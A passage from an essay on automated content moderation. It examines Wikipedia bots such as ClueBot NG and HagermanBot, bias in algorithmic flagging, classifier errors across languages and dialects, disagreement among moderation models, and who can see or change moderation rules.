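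How much this helps depends on how many people review the queue. Tonneau and colleagues simulated the process using the number of moderators the company had reported for each of six languages. In the simulation, review prevented only about a quarter of users' engagement with hateful tweets, a stand-in for exposure. They estimate that preventing 80% of this engagement in English would have cost about 1.3% of the company's annual revenue. They conclude that hate stays up because platforms spend too little on reviewing it, not because of limits in detection. The simulation assumes prompt review and uses one day of tweets, so the exact cost is uncertain.

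### ClueBot NG and the people behind it

Wikipedia's best-known anti-vandalism bot, ClueBot NG, relies on a strict threshold and a lot of human work. Earlier bots mainly used lists of bad words, while ClueBot NG uses a classifier trained on edits that Wikipedians have marked as vandalism or acceptable. It scores each new edit, taking the editor's past contributions into account. If the score exceeds the threshold, the bot undoes the edit and posts a warning on the editor's talk page.

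De Laat (2015), in *The use of software tools and autonomous bots against vandalism*, reported that an anti-vandalism bot typically checked an edit within five seconds and reversed about one edit a minute. It had reversed almost three million edits since 2011.

The bot's operators first set a maximum false-positive rate, the share of good edits that the bot may wrongly reverse, and then choose a threshold that keeps the bot within it. On their Wikipedia page, they have given the limit as 0.1% and estimated that the bot catches about 40% of vandalism at that setting, compared with about 55% under an earlier limit of 0.25%. If 5% of 100,000 edits were vandalism, the bot would reverse about 2,000 bad edits and at most 95 good ones, leaving about 3,000 bad edits for people to find.

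De Laat attributes the strict limit to how strongly people react to a false reprimand from a bot. As a result, many edits that the bot rates as fairly certain vandalism get through. Volunteers look for these with programs such as Huggle and STiki, which score edits and put the most suspicious at the top of a queue. People also have to deal with factual problems in edits, because the bot cannot determine whether a claim is true or whether a linked page supports it.

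Geiger and Aaron Halfaker studied periods when ClueBot NG was out of service. Volunteers still removed the obvious vandalism, but it took twice as long, according to reframe[Tech], a project of the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung.

Even with a strict limit on false positives, some good edits are deleted. reframe[Tech] describes a new user called Ariana, who added that the actor Ellie Kemper was voicing a role in a children's television series. This was true, but the edit was short, full of names and badly formatted, and ClueBot NG deleted it. The bot left a link for reporting mistakes, which Ariana didn't use, and she made no more edits over the next few days. A false-positive rate counts only the one deleted edit, but Wikipedia may also have lost everything she would have written later.

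The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit organisation that hosts Wikipedia, has built a similar tool called Automoderator. Turkish Wikipedia began using it in 2024. Each community decides whether to switch the tool on and how cautious it should be, so the people affected by its mistakes have some say in the threshold at which it acts.

### Anonymous editors

Wikipedia lets people edit without registering an account. When de Laat was writing, these anonymous editors made about 15% of all edits and committed much more vandalism than registered editors. A tool that treats anonymity as a warning sign therefore catches more vandals for the same effort.

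De Laat still objects to targeting anonymous editors as a group, because he thinks it implies that all of them are up to no good. He compares it to police profiles that include race. He accepts that software may consider how an editor has behaved, including earlier warnings, and he defends extra checks on new accounts. He also borrows an example about plagiarism software, which a university can fairly require for every student's papers but not for only those of athletes or transfer students.

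He also worries that the same ground for suspicion can count twice. Huggle and STiki scored an edit as more suspicious if its author was anonymous. The volunteer reviewing the edit could then see that the author was anonymous and, perhaps unconsciously, judge it more harshly for the same reason. STiki's score also depended on when and where people edited, so edits made by Americans during working hours were treated as mildly suspicious.

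The comparison with race seems stretched, because almost anyone can register an account in a minute or two. The worry about double counting is more serious. It depends on whether algorithmic flags make volunteers stricter or more lenient with anonymous editors, which researchers can measure.

*Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness* (TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker, 2020) examines algorithmic flagging on 23 language editions of Wikipedia between January 2019 and March 2020. A machine-learning system called ORES scored how likely each edit was to be damaging. Volunteers who turned on a feature of the recent-changes page saw a coloured flag beside edits that scored above certain thresholds, and decided for themselves what to do.

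The researchers compared edits scoring just above a threshold with edits scoring just below it. These edits should be about equally good, so the flag probably caused any sudden jump in reversals at the threshold. The table shows the estimated chance that someone reversed an edit within 48 hours. A user page is a Wikipedian's profile, and editors who lack one are often newcomers.

| Flag | Editor | Just below the threshold | Just above it |
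|---|---|---|---|
| Maybe damaging | No account | 13.5% | 19.2% |
| Maybe damaging | Account | 4.6% | 14.3% |
| Likely damaging | No account | 33.5% | 50.2% |
| Likely damaging | Account | 15.5% | 44.5% |
| Maybe damaging | Account but no user page | 5.6% | 18.1% |
| Maybe damaging | Account and user page | 4.0% | 7.4% |

When edits weren't flagged, volunteers reversed anonymous ones two to three times as often as similarly scored edits by registered editors. Flags narrowed this gap from 18 percentage points to about 6 at the "likely damaging" threshold. In that sense they made Wikipedia's treatment of anonymous editors fairer, contrary to de Laat's worry. But the gap narrowed because flags increased reversals for everyone, and more so for registered editors, who lost much of the benefit of the doubt.

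More reversals are an improvement only if the edits deserved to be reversed. TeBlunthuis and colleagues measured how often a third editor undid a reversal, which suggests that the reversal was unjustified. For anonymous editors, the share of reversals undone fell slightly at the "likely damaging" threshold, from 3.08% to 2.81%. The extra reversals were therefore probably not much less justified than the usual ones, although few people may bother to undo an unjustified reversal of an anonymous edit.

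By contrast, flags at the "maybe damaging" threshold widened the gap in reversals between editors with and without user pages, which had been small. A flag more than tripled the chance of reversal for editors without a user page and raised it much less for editors with one. TeBlunthuis and colleagues suggest that volunteers may not have been overly suspicious of editors without user pages to begin with. ORES was also biased against both these editors and anonymous editors, and for those without user pages the bias may have outweighed any benefit.

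The study covers only edits near the thresholds, so it doesn't show whether Wikipedia as a whole became fairer after it introduced the flags. It does show that an arbitrary threshold can have a large effect. At the lowest threshold, a flag roughly tripled an edit's overall chance of reversal, from under 6% to about 17%, although edits just above and below it were nearly identical. The researchers see some promise in ranking edits, as Huggle does, because a volunteer's attention then declines gradually down the list.

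### Languages and dialects

People cannot change their first language as easily as an anonymous editor can register an account. The best-known figure on moderation errors by language comes from internal documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen leaked from Meta, Facebook's owner. According to EFF, an American digital rights group, Meta's algorithms for detecting terrorist content "incorrectly deleted nonviolent Arabic-language content 77 percent of the time".

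The wording is ambiguous, but it probably means that 77% of the Arabic posts the algorithms deleted were nonviolent, which would be a precision of 23%. It can hardly mean that Meta deleted 77% of all nonviolent posts in Arabic, since very few would have been left. Terrorist posts are rare, so a detector could have such low precision while deleting only a tiny fraction of innocent posts. Without the same figure for English, we can't tell whether the algorithms were worse in Arabic. The figure is several years old, but EFF says that researchers in the region still report excessive removals and that ways to correct wrong decisions have all but collapsed.

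The Twitter study is better evidence of a gap between languages because it applied the same test to all of them. Tonneau and colleagues found that classifiers performed particularly badly in non-European languages. A lack of training data cannot fully explain the gap, since the classifiers also did worse in English than in several other European languages.

Staffing adds to the disparity. In the simulation, about 1,000 moderators were enough to prevent most exposure to hate in German, while Arabic needed at least ten times as many for a similar result. With the staff the company reported, Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese were effectively unmoderated. Speakers of a neglected language can therefore suffer from both kinds of mistake, as bad classifiers remove innocent posts and abuse stays up.

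Some errors start with the labels in the training data. EFF cites a 2025 report by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American research and advocacy group, that describes inconsistencies and mistakes in datasets for languages such as Maghrebi Arabic and Kiswahili. These occur because companies hire few annotators who speak the languages, and because the languages keep changing.

Dialects within a language cause similar problems. *Confronting Abusive Language Online* (Kiritchenko, Nejadgholi and Fraser, 2020) describes a 2019 finding that some leading detectors of toxic language were 1.5 times as likely to mark posts as offensive if the writer was Black. The disparity was larger for posts in African American English. Those detectors are old, but *Lost in Moderation* (2025) reports that commercial moderation services still flag acceptable posts and miss offensive ones when people vary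 their language.

An average can hide a gap like this. In the forum example, the stricter setting wrongly flagged 0.05% of innocent comments, or 495 of them. Suppose that 5% of the innocent comments are in a dialect for which the rate is 0.5%. Speakers of that dialect would then receive about 248 of the wrong flags, half the total, and the overall precision would still be 91%.

### Models that disagree with one another

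Some errors follow no pattern that anyone could explain to the person affected. In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) trained a model for detecting toxic text 40 times on the same data, changing only the random seed, a number that sets some of the model's starting values and the order of the training examples. They kept the 35 versions that were about as accurate as an existing model of the same type.

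For 34% of the test posts, at least two of these 35 copies gave opposite answers. In a second experiment with 16 copies of another model, the figure was 24%. In the first experiment, conflicts were somewhat more common for posts attacking LGBTQ people (about 35%) than for posts attacking women or men (about 30%).

The 34% makes disagreement sound more common than it was, because a post counts even if only one of the 35 copies disagrees with the rest. Two copies picked at random disagreed on 8% of posts. Several of the datasets were also deliberately difficult, but that doesn't explain all the disagreement, since copies sometimes disagreed about posts on which the human annotators had been unanimous.

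Gomez and colleagues compare the situation to a judge who decides cases by flipping a coin. The comparison is imperfect because a platform that installs one copy flips the coin only once, so two people who post the same words get the same treatment. It works better from the point of view of someone whose post is deleted. If an equally accurate copy would have left the post up, the platform may have no better explanation for the deletion than the random seed.

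Later work on language models found large differences between products. Fasching and Lelkes tested seven systems from 2024 and 2025 on more than 1.3 million artificial English sentences, made by inserting the names of 125 groups into the same phrases. For hateful sentences about "woke people", the average score ranged from 0.417 with OpenAI's moderation service to 0.943 with Mistral's. The systems agreed much more about sentences containing some of the most severe slurs.

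The systems also disagreed when a sentence praised a group but used a slur to name it. For such sentences about Black people, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave scores between 0.855 and 0.998, while OpenAI's service gave scores between 0.018 and 0.142. Claude seems to treat a slur as hateful in itself, while OpenAI's service seems to consider the whole sentence. The researchers deliberately gave the general-purpose models no definition of hate speech, so a written policy might have reduced the disagreement.

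A single model's decisions can be fairly consistent when it has a written policy. In the Bluesky study, varying the amount of detail in a model's instructions changed only 4 to 5% of its decisions on the random posts. But the annotators considered an even smaller share of those posts unsafe, so the number of changed decisions could still be large compared with the number of posts that anyone would consider removing.

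Human moderators aren't a fixed standard either. *The Gray Area* (2026) examines disagreements among Reddit moderators and how well a version of Meta's Llama model predicts an individual moderator's decisions. The model matched experienced moderators somewhat more often than inexperienced ones, but was weak on trolling and other subtle misbehaviour. It also agreed with moderators' removals more often than with their approvals. A forum that replaced its moderators with such a model might therefore treat doubtful cases less leniently.

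## What changes when a norm is enforced every time and at once

Software can cause trouble even when it applies a rule correctly. Many rules are bearable partly because people enforce them only now and then. When a program enforces such a rule every time, the rule can become much stricter even if its wording stays the same. The best-documented example involves a very minor Wikipedia rule that people should sign their comments.

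### HagermanBot

Wikipedians discuss articles on talk pages, which in 2006 worked like the articles. To comment, an editor opened the page, typed some text and saved it. The author's name appeared beside the comment only if the author added it, usually by typing four tildes (~~~~), which the software turned into a linked name and the time. Signing comments was a guideline for everyone, but many people forgot or didn't bother, and readers then had to search the page's history to find out who had written what, and when.

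Some volunteers filled in the missing names. R. Stuart Geiger's chapter in Lovink and Tkacz describes one of them, ZeroOne, who spent twenty minutes one day in October 2006 marking eight comments as unsigned and adding the author and date of each. ZeroOne suggested that a bot could do this instead, but the discussion ended after about a dozen comments.

Another editor, Hagerman, wrote such a bot anyway, possibly without knowing about the suggestion. On 1 December he submitted it to the committee that vets Wikipedia's bots. One member asked for a demonstration and a technical detail, then approved the bot about 24 hours later, with nobody else taking part.

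HagermanBot started running just after midnight on 3 December and signed 790 comments that day. One person working at ZeroOne's pace would have needed about 33 hours to sign that many. The bot made just over 5,000 edits in the next five days, and more edits in December than any human editor.

Some complaints were about bugs, which Hagerman fixed promptly. Others were about the bot working as he intended. People who liked to go back and sign a comment afterwards found that the bot had already signed it, and one called the notice embarrassing because it made them look as if they had flouted the guideline. Some didn't want a bot editing messages on their own talk pages, and Hagerman accommodated them. Those who didn't want a bot touching their own comments were harder to satisfy.

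One of them, Sensemaker, ended each comment by typing "-Sensemaker" by hand. The bot didn't recognise this as a signature and added a notice, which Sensemaker usually deleted. After this had happened about a dozen times in a few days, Sensemaker asked Hagerman how to make it stop. Hagerman agreed within ten minutes to exclude Sensemaker and changed the code a quarter of an hour later. Then an editor called Fyslee objected that a typed name doesn't show when someone wrote a comment, which readers need to know to follow a discussion. Hagerman reversed the exclusion, and Sensemaker complained in an unsigned comment, which the bot signed.

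### Who should have to change the rule

Sensemaker asked the committee to require a way of opting out. Administrators and other editors joined the discussion, which soon turned from timestamps to other issues.

HagermanBot's supporters argued that it only did what volunteers had long done under a guideline the community had already accepted, and that anyone who disliked the result should persuade the community to amend the guideline. Critics replied that a person who occasionally corrects a comment differs from a program that ensures total compliance with its own interpretation of a rule. They thought Hagerman needed fresh agreement to keep the bot running. Sensemaker added that the bot might be convenient for other people, but asked them not to force it for that reason on someone who had expressly refused it, a courtesy Sensemaker would show them.

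The supporters relied on the text of the guideline, while the critics relied on how people had been applying it. If a norm consists of what people expect of one another, as Bicchieri holds, then the norm in 2006 probably allowed for a good deal of noncompliance. Under the guideline itself, nobody was supposed to be punished for failing to sign. An editor who had left comments unsigned for a year without anyone mentioning it could reasonably conclude that signing was optional. Other editors thought it was close to compulsory, and the two groups had little reason to discover that they disagreed until the bot arrived.

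This makes the supporters' position less neutral than it sounds. Hagerman had changed what happened to people who didn't sign, and his allies then asked those people to win a majority before it could be changed back. But if every new way of enforcing an agreed rule needed a vote, a few objectors could stall useful work indefinitely.

### Opting out

On 6 December, an editor named Rich Farmbrough agreed with Hagerman about the guideline but suggested a list of people whom the bot would leave alone. He cited the principle that "bots are better behaved than people", which he thought Wikipedia needed to avoid "botophobia". Hagerman accepted this compromise the next day.

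People could already make the bot skip a piece of text in two ways, one of which was a hidden tag. Hagerman had meant these for text that was not a comment, such as a banner announcing that someone had proposed an article for deletion. He had begged people not to use them to get around the guideline, but the new list allowed people to get around it.

The opt-out list helped Hagerman at least as much as it helped his critics, because it is hard to keep arguing that someone is violating your rights after they have offered to stop. Complaints kept coming for weeks. In January 2007 one editor asked, "Who gave you the right to do this?", and wanted to know why Hagerman hadn't got the official policy changed instead. Hagerman pointed to the bot's approval and invited the editor to opt out. But the offer settled the matter only for whoever complained, and did nothing for newcomers who had never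 heard of the list. Another editor had argued that the bot should sign only for people who had asked it to.

Farmbrough soon extended the idea to other bots. The operator of PocKleanBot, which messaged people to ask them to tidy up articles they had once edited, had launched it without approval, and Wikipedians promptly banned it. Many wanted such a bot to message only people who had signed up, but the operator replied that it would be useless without unsolicited messages. Farmbrough then created a template called "nobots", a short piece of code that editors can put on a page to ask bots to keep off it. Editors can also list bots that are still allowed. The template works only if a bot's programmer has written the bot to check for it and comply with it.

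HagermanBot began obeying the template on 18 December. Two days later, a member of the approvals committee asked the operator of another bot to do the same. He published 75 lines of code, which other programmers cut to four lines and translated into five programming languages. Developers later built the code into common bot-writing software and turned it on by default. The committee never made it compulsory for every bot, but operators often had to justify leaving it out, and the committee refused some bots because they offered no way to opt out.

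### How a loose guideline became binding

HagermanBot's most obvious change was to check every comment. Suppose an editor posts 200 comments a year and signs none of them, and volunteers notice one in twenty. Volunteers would send the editor ten notices a year, while a bot would send 200. An editor who might take ten notices as help from passers-by could take 200 as an order.

Volunteers sometimes took days or weeks to add a missing signature, so authors had time to add it themselves. A bot that acts at once also catches people who were about to sign. For them, the guideline changed from "sign your comments" to "sign your comments before you press save", a stricter rule that nobody had proposed.

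A volunteer who had added a notice to Sensemaker's comments a dozen times, and seen Sensemaker delete it nearly every time, would probably have given up or started a conversation. People who enforce norms keep deciding whether a breach is worth the trouble, and so they exempt a lot of harmless behaviour that no rule mentions. Hagerman's bot kept adding the notice without making any such decision, so Sensemaker had to contact Hagerman himself.

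Consistent, immediate enforcement made the bot's definition of a signature more important. When people enforced the guideline, they could accept a hand-typed name as close enough. Once the bot checked every comment, a signature was in practice whatever Hagerman's code recognised.

### The case for keeping enforcement inefficient

Hartzog and colleagues, who helped run the speeding experiment at West Point, developed a theory about this problem. They were writing about police and courts, and they divide law enforcement into three stages:

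- **Surveillance** covers everything that leads someone, or some device, to conclude that a crime may have taken place.
- **Analysis** means identifying the suspect and deciding on guilt and the sentence.
- **Action** means carrying the sentence out.

A red-light camera system can automate all three. A camera photographs the car, a computer looks up the owner from the number plate, and a machine prints and posts the fine.

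Automating one stage of enforcement creates pressure to automate the next. If cameras report far more violations than officers can review, a city has to ignore most of them, hire more officers or let a computer decide. Hartzog and colleagues therefore propose a conservation principle, under which anyone who makes one stage more efficient and predictable should deliberately preserve a roughly proportional amount of inefficiency and indeterminacy elsewhere in the process. Inefficiency here means that enforcement takes time and effort, and indeterminacy means that the outcome isn't fixed in advance, usually because a person can still take the circumstances into account. For example, if cameras detect violations, an officer should review what they flag, and if a machine issues the fines, a person should hear the appeals.

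Each morning Steve Silva, a police officer in Modesto, California, had about 40 possible violations from the city's red-light cameras, and he spent a few hours checking them one by one. He rejected about 20%, or roughly eight a day, because the photograph was blurred, the driver couldn't be identified or the car was too close to the line to call. An ordinance drafted in Iowa City went much further. It barred the city from using automatic traffic surveillance unless an officer saw the violation and issued the ticket on the spot, which gives up most of the savings that cameras offer.

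Inefficiency comes from legal limits as well as from people in the loop. Police, for example, need authorisation before they can tap a phone. Hartzog and colleagues also think the law should sometimes permit countermeasures, which are steps people take to frustrate surveillance, such as wearing a mask to defeat facial recognition.

The main reason for all this is that lawmakers probably wrote many rules on the assumption that enforcement would be expensive and therefore rare. Some arithmetic shows why this matters. Let q be the probability that the authorities catch a given violation and s the size of the fine. The expected cost of a violation is then q × s. Suppose a town fines speeding drivers $200 and its police catch one violation in 40. The expected cost is

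1/40 × $200 = $5

If violators are caught one time in 40 and fined $200, the expected cost of a violation is $5. When cameras catch every violation, the expected cost rises to $200, which makes the penalty 40 times as harsh under the same law. In the West Point experiment, a typical driver could have received more than 500 tickets in an hour on a commuting route. At most two police cars were on duty there on any day, and often there were none.

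Hartzog and colleagues also argue that societies need some lawbreaking in order to change, and mention Thoreau, Gandhi and Martin Luther King. This argument seems weaker against cameras, because people who practise civil disobedience usually act in public and don't need to escape notice. It is stronger against code that makes an act impossible, because such code prevents open disobedience too.

The theory is hard to apply in practice because "in proportion" has no unit. Nobody can say how many hours of an officer's time make up for one camera. A human reviewer may also contribute less than the theory requires because, as Hartzog and colleagues themselves point out, people tend to trust automated decisions even when they suspect a malfunction. Officer Silva's rejections show that a reviewer can resist this tendency, but reviewers in a city with 4,000 flagged cars each morning would struggle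 to give each one the same attention.

### The case for enforcing rules fully

When police can stop only a few of the many drivers who speed, they have to choose which ones. Hartzog and colleagues acknowledge that this is a serious problem for their theory and quote the legal scholar Elizabeth Joh. Joh argues that police often use traffic violations as a pretext to stop drivers they want to investigate for something else, and that stereotypes influence whom they pick. Each stop demoralises the driver, and hundreds or thousands of them alienate a whole community. A camera that tickets every speeding car does not pick drivers by race, and replacing traffic stops with cameras would remove the pretext.

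On this view, leniency is a benefit that enforcers give more often to people they already trust. Similarly, TeBlunthuis and colleagues found that Wikipedia volunteers give registered editors the benefit of the doubt more often than they give it to anonymous ones. People who defend discretion are usually thinking of a sensible officer who waves an ambulance driver through, while its critics are thinking of a driver whom the same officer has stopped for the third time in a month.

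Patchy enforcement can also keep bad rules in place. If a speed limit is far too low but police ticket only one violation in 40, most drivers have little reason to campaign against it. Under full enforcement, council members get tickets too, and they will probably raise the limit. The remedy for 500 tickets an hour would then be to rewrite the law with a sensible definition of the offence and a published tolerance. If lawmakers set the fine on the assumption that police would rarely catch anyone, they can lower it. With perfect detection and a $5 fine, the town in the example collects just as much for the same amount of speeding, but it charges $5 for every violation instead of $200 for one in 40.

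This is a strong argument for offences that are easy to define and measure. But it assumes that the people who can change a rule will do so once it starts to hurt people. Philadelphia earned $17 million in fines from red-light cameras in 2013, and a city with that much income from fines has a reason to leave a harsh rule alone. Lawmakers also can't write every valid excuse into a rule in advance, such as rushing an injured child to hospital. And bias can remain in the choice of where to put the cameras.

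The two sides are partly talking about different things, because discretion has several effects. It reduces the total amount of punishment, makes room for excuses, and lets enforcers choose their targets. A system can have one of these effects without the others. A program that ignored 19 out of 20 breaches at random would be as lenient as a busy police force without singling anyone out, but it would be no better at recognising an emergency than a program that punished every breach. Hearing excuses requires judgement, but this can happen after the ticket, when the driver asks for a review, instead of at the roadside. The reviewer could still be biased, but would have to deal with everyone who asked, not only the drivers an officer had picked.

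### Both arguments applied to HagermanBot

HagermanBot automated all the stages that Hartzog and colleagues describe. It monitored the talk pages, identified unsigned comments and posted the notices, with no person involved. Their theory roughly predicts the trouble that followed, and the nobots template is a nearly ideal example of a permitted countermeasure.

The opt-out list, however, exempted everyone who asked, whatever their reason, and nobody else, so it did not bring back judgement about individual cases. A ten-minute delay before the bot acted might have done more good, because it would have given people who were about to sign time to do so, including those who would never have found the list.

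The argument for full enforcement is also partly right, because enforcing a norm every time can start a debate about it. Volunteers had been adding signatures for some time without much debate about whether signing was compulsory, but the bot provoked one within days. Nothing in Geiger's account suggests that the volunteers had singled anyone out, however, so the bot had little unfairness to correct. The settlement, which let people opt out, may even have introduced some, since it favoured those confident enough to complain. The opt-out was acceptable because so little was at stake, but it would not be acceptable to let vandals opt out of ClueBot NG, which reverts vandalism.

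Wikipedia later did something closer to changing the rule and the penalty. Its signature policy now requires people to sign their comments, and the site's newer reply tool adds signatures automatically. Another bot, SineBot, took over signing comments that people leave unsigned. In *Signatures/Archive 11*, from the signature policy's talk page, an editor asked for a setting that would let SineBot sign people's posts "without calling us out" for having forgotten.

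This was in effect a request for a milder penalty. People can tolerate an occasional public notice that they broke a guideline, but it grates when it follows every lapse. A signature added without comment bothers hardly anyone, however often it happens. The reply tool adds one for everyone who uses it. It enforces the norm more completely than HagermanBot did, and without a reprimand, because the person writing never gets the chance to break the rule. It would not have satisfied Sensemaker, who objected to the standard signature itself.

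### When bots undo each other's work

A program's persistence causes a different problem when another program has incompatible instructions. The two bots can keep reversing each other's edits until somebody notices, whereas two people would usually get bored, start talking or end up blocked.

*Even good bots fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2017) examines reverts in 13 language editions of Wikipedia between 2001 and 2010. A revert undoes another editor's change by restoring an earlier version of the article. Over the decade, the average bot on the English edition reverted other bots 105 times, while the average human editor reverted other people three times. Disputes between people tended to flare up quickly, whereas bots typically reverted each other about once a month, sometimes for years. Bots were also more likely than people to answer a revert with one of their own.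 The paper attributes the conflicts between bots to a lack of formal coordination among the volunteers who run them.

In *Our knowledge of how automated agents interact is rather poor* (Yasseri, Floridi and Sutcliffe, 2017), an interview about the study, Luciano Floridi concluded that even good mechanisms can't ensure a good outcome without rules that promote collaboration.

The figure of 105 is less striking given that bots make far more edits than people do. Tsvetkova and colleagues report that reverts made up a smaller share of bots' edits than of people's. Most of the disagreements involved bots that maintained links between language editions. Wikipedia began moving those links to a central database, Wikidata, in 2013, and the researchers believed the conflict had since stopped.

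A replication disputes that most of it was conflict in the first place. Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, examined seven language editions up to the end of 2016 and investigated what the bots had been doing. One supposed fight concerned a page whose only function was to redirect readers to the article on relations between Japan and the United States:

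1. In February 2009 an editor renamed the article, adding spaces around the dash in its title. The redirect now pointed to the old title, which itself redirected to the new one.
2. Xqbot, which fixes such double redirects, pointed the page straight to the new title.
3. Seven months later, another editor took the spaces out again.
4. DarknessBot, running the same code as Xqbot, pointed the page back to the earlier title.

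DarknessBot's edit counts as a revert because it restored the page to the version before Xqbot's edit. But both bots followed the same rules for redirects, and were only making updates needed because people had changed their minds about a dash.

Bots reverted other bots' edits to articles 561,936 times, and 95.8% of these reverts fixed double redirects or maintained links between languages. Half of the reverts came more than 62 days after the original edit. In about 94% of cases, the bot whose edit had been undone never reverted the other bot on the same article. Geiger and Halfaker conclude that genuine conflict made up at most 4% of the reverts and probably about 0.5%.

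This is compatible with the finding that bots often revert each other in turn. Tsvetkova and colleagues followed each pair of bots across all the articles they edited, whereas Geiger and Halfaker looked at each pair one article at a time. Two bots that maintain links on thousands of pages can revert each other dozens of times without doing so twice on the same page.

The replication is more convincing about what a revert means, because the researchers read the edits and the discussions around them and published their data and code. But its figure of 0.5% may be too low for the earlier period. The later data include the move to Wikidata, when a single bot, Addbot, removed 146,614 links that other bots had added. The communities concerned had approved the removals, so they add many harmless reverts to the total and lower the percentage. Both researchers were also long-standing Wikipedians,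 and Halfaker worked for the foundation that hosts the site.

Most of the genuine conflicts were accidents. Mathbot, which maintained lists of mathematical topics, wrote certain links in a long form that another bot, FrescoBot, was programmed to shorten. Mathbot then restored the long form in its next daily update. The bots reversed each other's edits 41 times between April 2010 and October 2012 before anyone noticed. Neither developer had strong feelings about it, and Mathbot's developer fixed the problem once someone pointed it out.

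Another pair of bots made 41 reverts on one page in four days in July 2016. Cyberbot II was supposed to add archived copies of web pages to references with dead links, but a bug made it delete part of each reference instead. AnomieBOT kept repairing the damage. Each bot made about five reverts a day, well over the three a day that Wikipedia allows an editor on one article. They reverted each other 396 times across 15 pages, while Cyberbot II kept labelling its edits as rescuing sources. After several people complained, Cyberbot II's developer switched it off, found the bug and restarted it.

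Geiger and Halfaker report that every conflict they came across had already been found and settled by Wikipedians. This is reassuring about Wikipedia, where bots have known operators and anyone can look up what a bot did. It is weaker evidence about platforms where outsiders can't see who runs the bots or what the bots did.

Disagreements between people about what bots should do were harder to settle. Mathbot also linked to pages that only redirect readers to another page, which Wikipedia's guidelines discourage, and other bots kept "fixing" those links. This time the developers disagreed, because mathematicians on the site found the links useful. Dozens of editors debated this for two months, writing 17,500 words, before agreeing that Mathbot would follow the guidelines in articles and keep a separate set of lists elsewhere.

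## Who writes, approves and can see the rules

Wikipedians could argue about Mathbot for two months because the bot's edits were public and its developer took part in the discussion. This was deliberation, meaning open discussion in which the people bound by a rule can argue about its content and application. Many moderation systems allow little of it. Members may discuss a norm at length, but somebody then turns it into a filter or prompt that the members never see.

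Suppose people on a site are tired of others writing in all capitals, and someone suggests that software should block any text that is mostly capital letters. The rule would also block some innocent text, such as a list of abbreviations. How the site is run determines whether anyone can point this out before the rule takes effect.

### Wikipedia's bots and filters

On Wikipedia, an editor could write a bot that undoes such edits. The process would go roughly like this:

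1. The editor looks for agreement that the task is worth doing.
2. The editor tests the bot in a protected trial, where it can't do much damage.
3. The editor submits the bot to the Bot Approvals Group, a committee of volunteers, which asks for logs of the trial.
4. The committee discusses the bot on a public page, including the harm it could do.
5. Once the committee approves the bot, it runs under its own account, so anyone can look up its edits.
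6. If the bot behaves erratically, the committee can suspend it.

According to de Laat, the committee doesn't let an anti-vandalism bot reverse a larger share of good edits than human patrollers do, which is about one in 400.

Wikipedia's bot policy gives the committee a technical and quality-control role. In *Bot policy/Archive 25*, from Wikipedia's bot policy talk page, an editor argued in 2011 that the committee therefore doesn't decide what the community wants. On this view, the bot's operator has to show that the community already supports the task. This stops a few technical experts from setting policy, but only if enough people notice the request. Hardly anyone noticed the request for HagermanBot, which one committee member approved after a day.

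When people do notice, they can stop a bot before anyone runs it. *The Wisdom of Bots*, a summary of several years of fieldwork on Wikipedia, reports that editors settle some of their deepest disagreements by debating which jobs to give bots. Wikipedians keep rejecting one of the most persistent proposals, a bot that would make every article use the same national variety of English.

The editor could also ask for an edit filter, which checks an edit before Wikipedia saves it. A filter can tag the edit for patrollers, ask its author to confirm it, or block it. It can also throttle an action, for example by allowing only one large deletion of text an hour. Close to a hundred filters were active when de Laat was writing, and Wikipedia's edit filter noticeboard has since listed 322.

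Anyone can request a filter or report a false positive on a public page, but only edit filter managers and some other trusted users can write filters. Most of the filters de Laat examined were public. Ordinary editors see only a short description of a private filter's target. Administrators, filter managers and a small group of "helpers" can read its code, but the helpers can't change it. There were 23 helpers, according to Wikipedia's edit filter helper policy.

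Wikipedians created the helper role by a public vote of about four to one in favour, recorded in *Edit filter noticeboard/Archive 3*. Most of the people debating it couldn't read the private filters themselves. Many opponents thought that anyone who wanted to read them should apply to become an administrator instead.

### A forum with a hidden configuration

A subreddit moderator could add the rule about capitals to AutoModerator in a few minutes, and nobody has to approve or test it first. Members normally can't read the configuration, so they might learn of the rule only when their comments disappear.

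The rule is just as easy to remove. According to a 2012 description quoted in *Automation in Moderation* (Bloch-Wehba, 2020), human moderators can always override AutoModerator's decisions. If a member complains about a missing list of abbreviations, a sensible moderator can restore the comment and fix the rule that evening, probably faster than Wikipedia's committee could. But a member who thinks the whole rule is silly can only leave or try to persuade the moderators.

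*Pika* (Wang, Vincent and colleagues, 2023) traces this concentration of power to the bulletin boards and mailing lists of the early internet. A community needed a technical administrator to run its server, and running it gave that person full control. Large companies now run the servers, but most platforms still give moderators powers that other members lack, and offer few alternatives.

Wang and colleagues also point out that rules written in code exclude people who can't program. This affects moderators as well as members. If only one moderator in a team of six can write search patterns, the others have to trust that the patterns do what the team agreed on.

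### A company's platform

On a large commercial platform, policy specialists write the public guidelines and adjust them with the help of moderators and outside experts. The guidelines might prohibit disruptive posts without defining them, so the specialists then have to decide whether posts in all capitals count as disruptive. They put the answer into internal instructions for reviewers, labels for a classifier or a prompt for a language model.

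Users can read the guidelines but usually not these later versions. Even the company's staff can't read the final version in any useful sense, because a trained model doesn't contain a list of its rules. A company that buys its model may not know how the supplier trained it.

Governments can add to this secrecy while trying to make platforms more responsible. Bloch-Wehba examines laws in Germany, Australia and the European Union that press platforms to remove unlawful material quickly, sometimes within 24 hours. These laws generally let companies choose how to comply, and companies tend to automate the work. She argues that the laws therefore give companies more power over speech, with little oversight. She made this legal argument in 2020, and some governments have since required platforms to disclose more about their moderation.

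The table compares the arrangements for the rule about capitals.

| Arrangement | Who can propose a change | Who can read the rule that the software applies | Who can stop the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia bot | Anyone, on a public page | Anyone can read the request and see the edits, and the code if the operator publishes it | The operator or the Bot Approvals Group |
| Private Wikipedia filter | Anyone, but without discussing the details in public | Administrators, filter managers and helpers | Filter managers |
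| Subreddit with a hidden configuration | Anyone, if the moderators are willing to listen | Moderators | Moderators, or Reddit itself |
| Company platform | Staff; users can only make suggestions | Some staff, and nobody fully if a model applies it | The company |

### A patrol that few people can join

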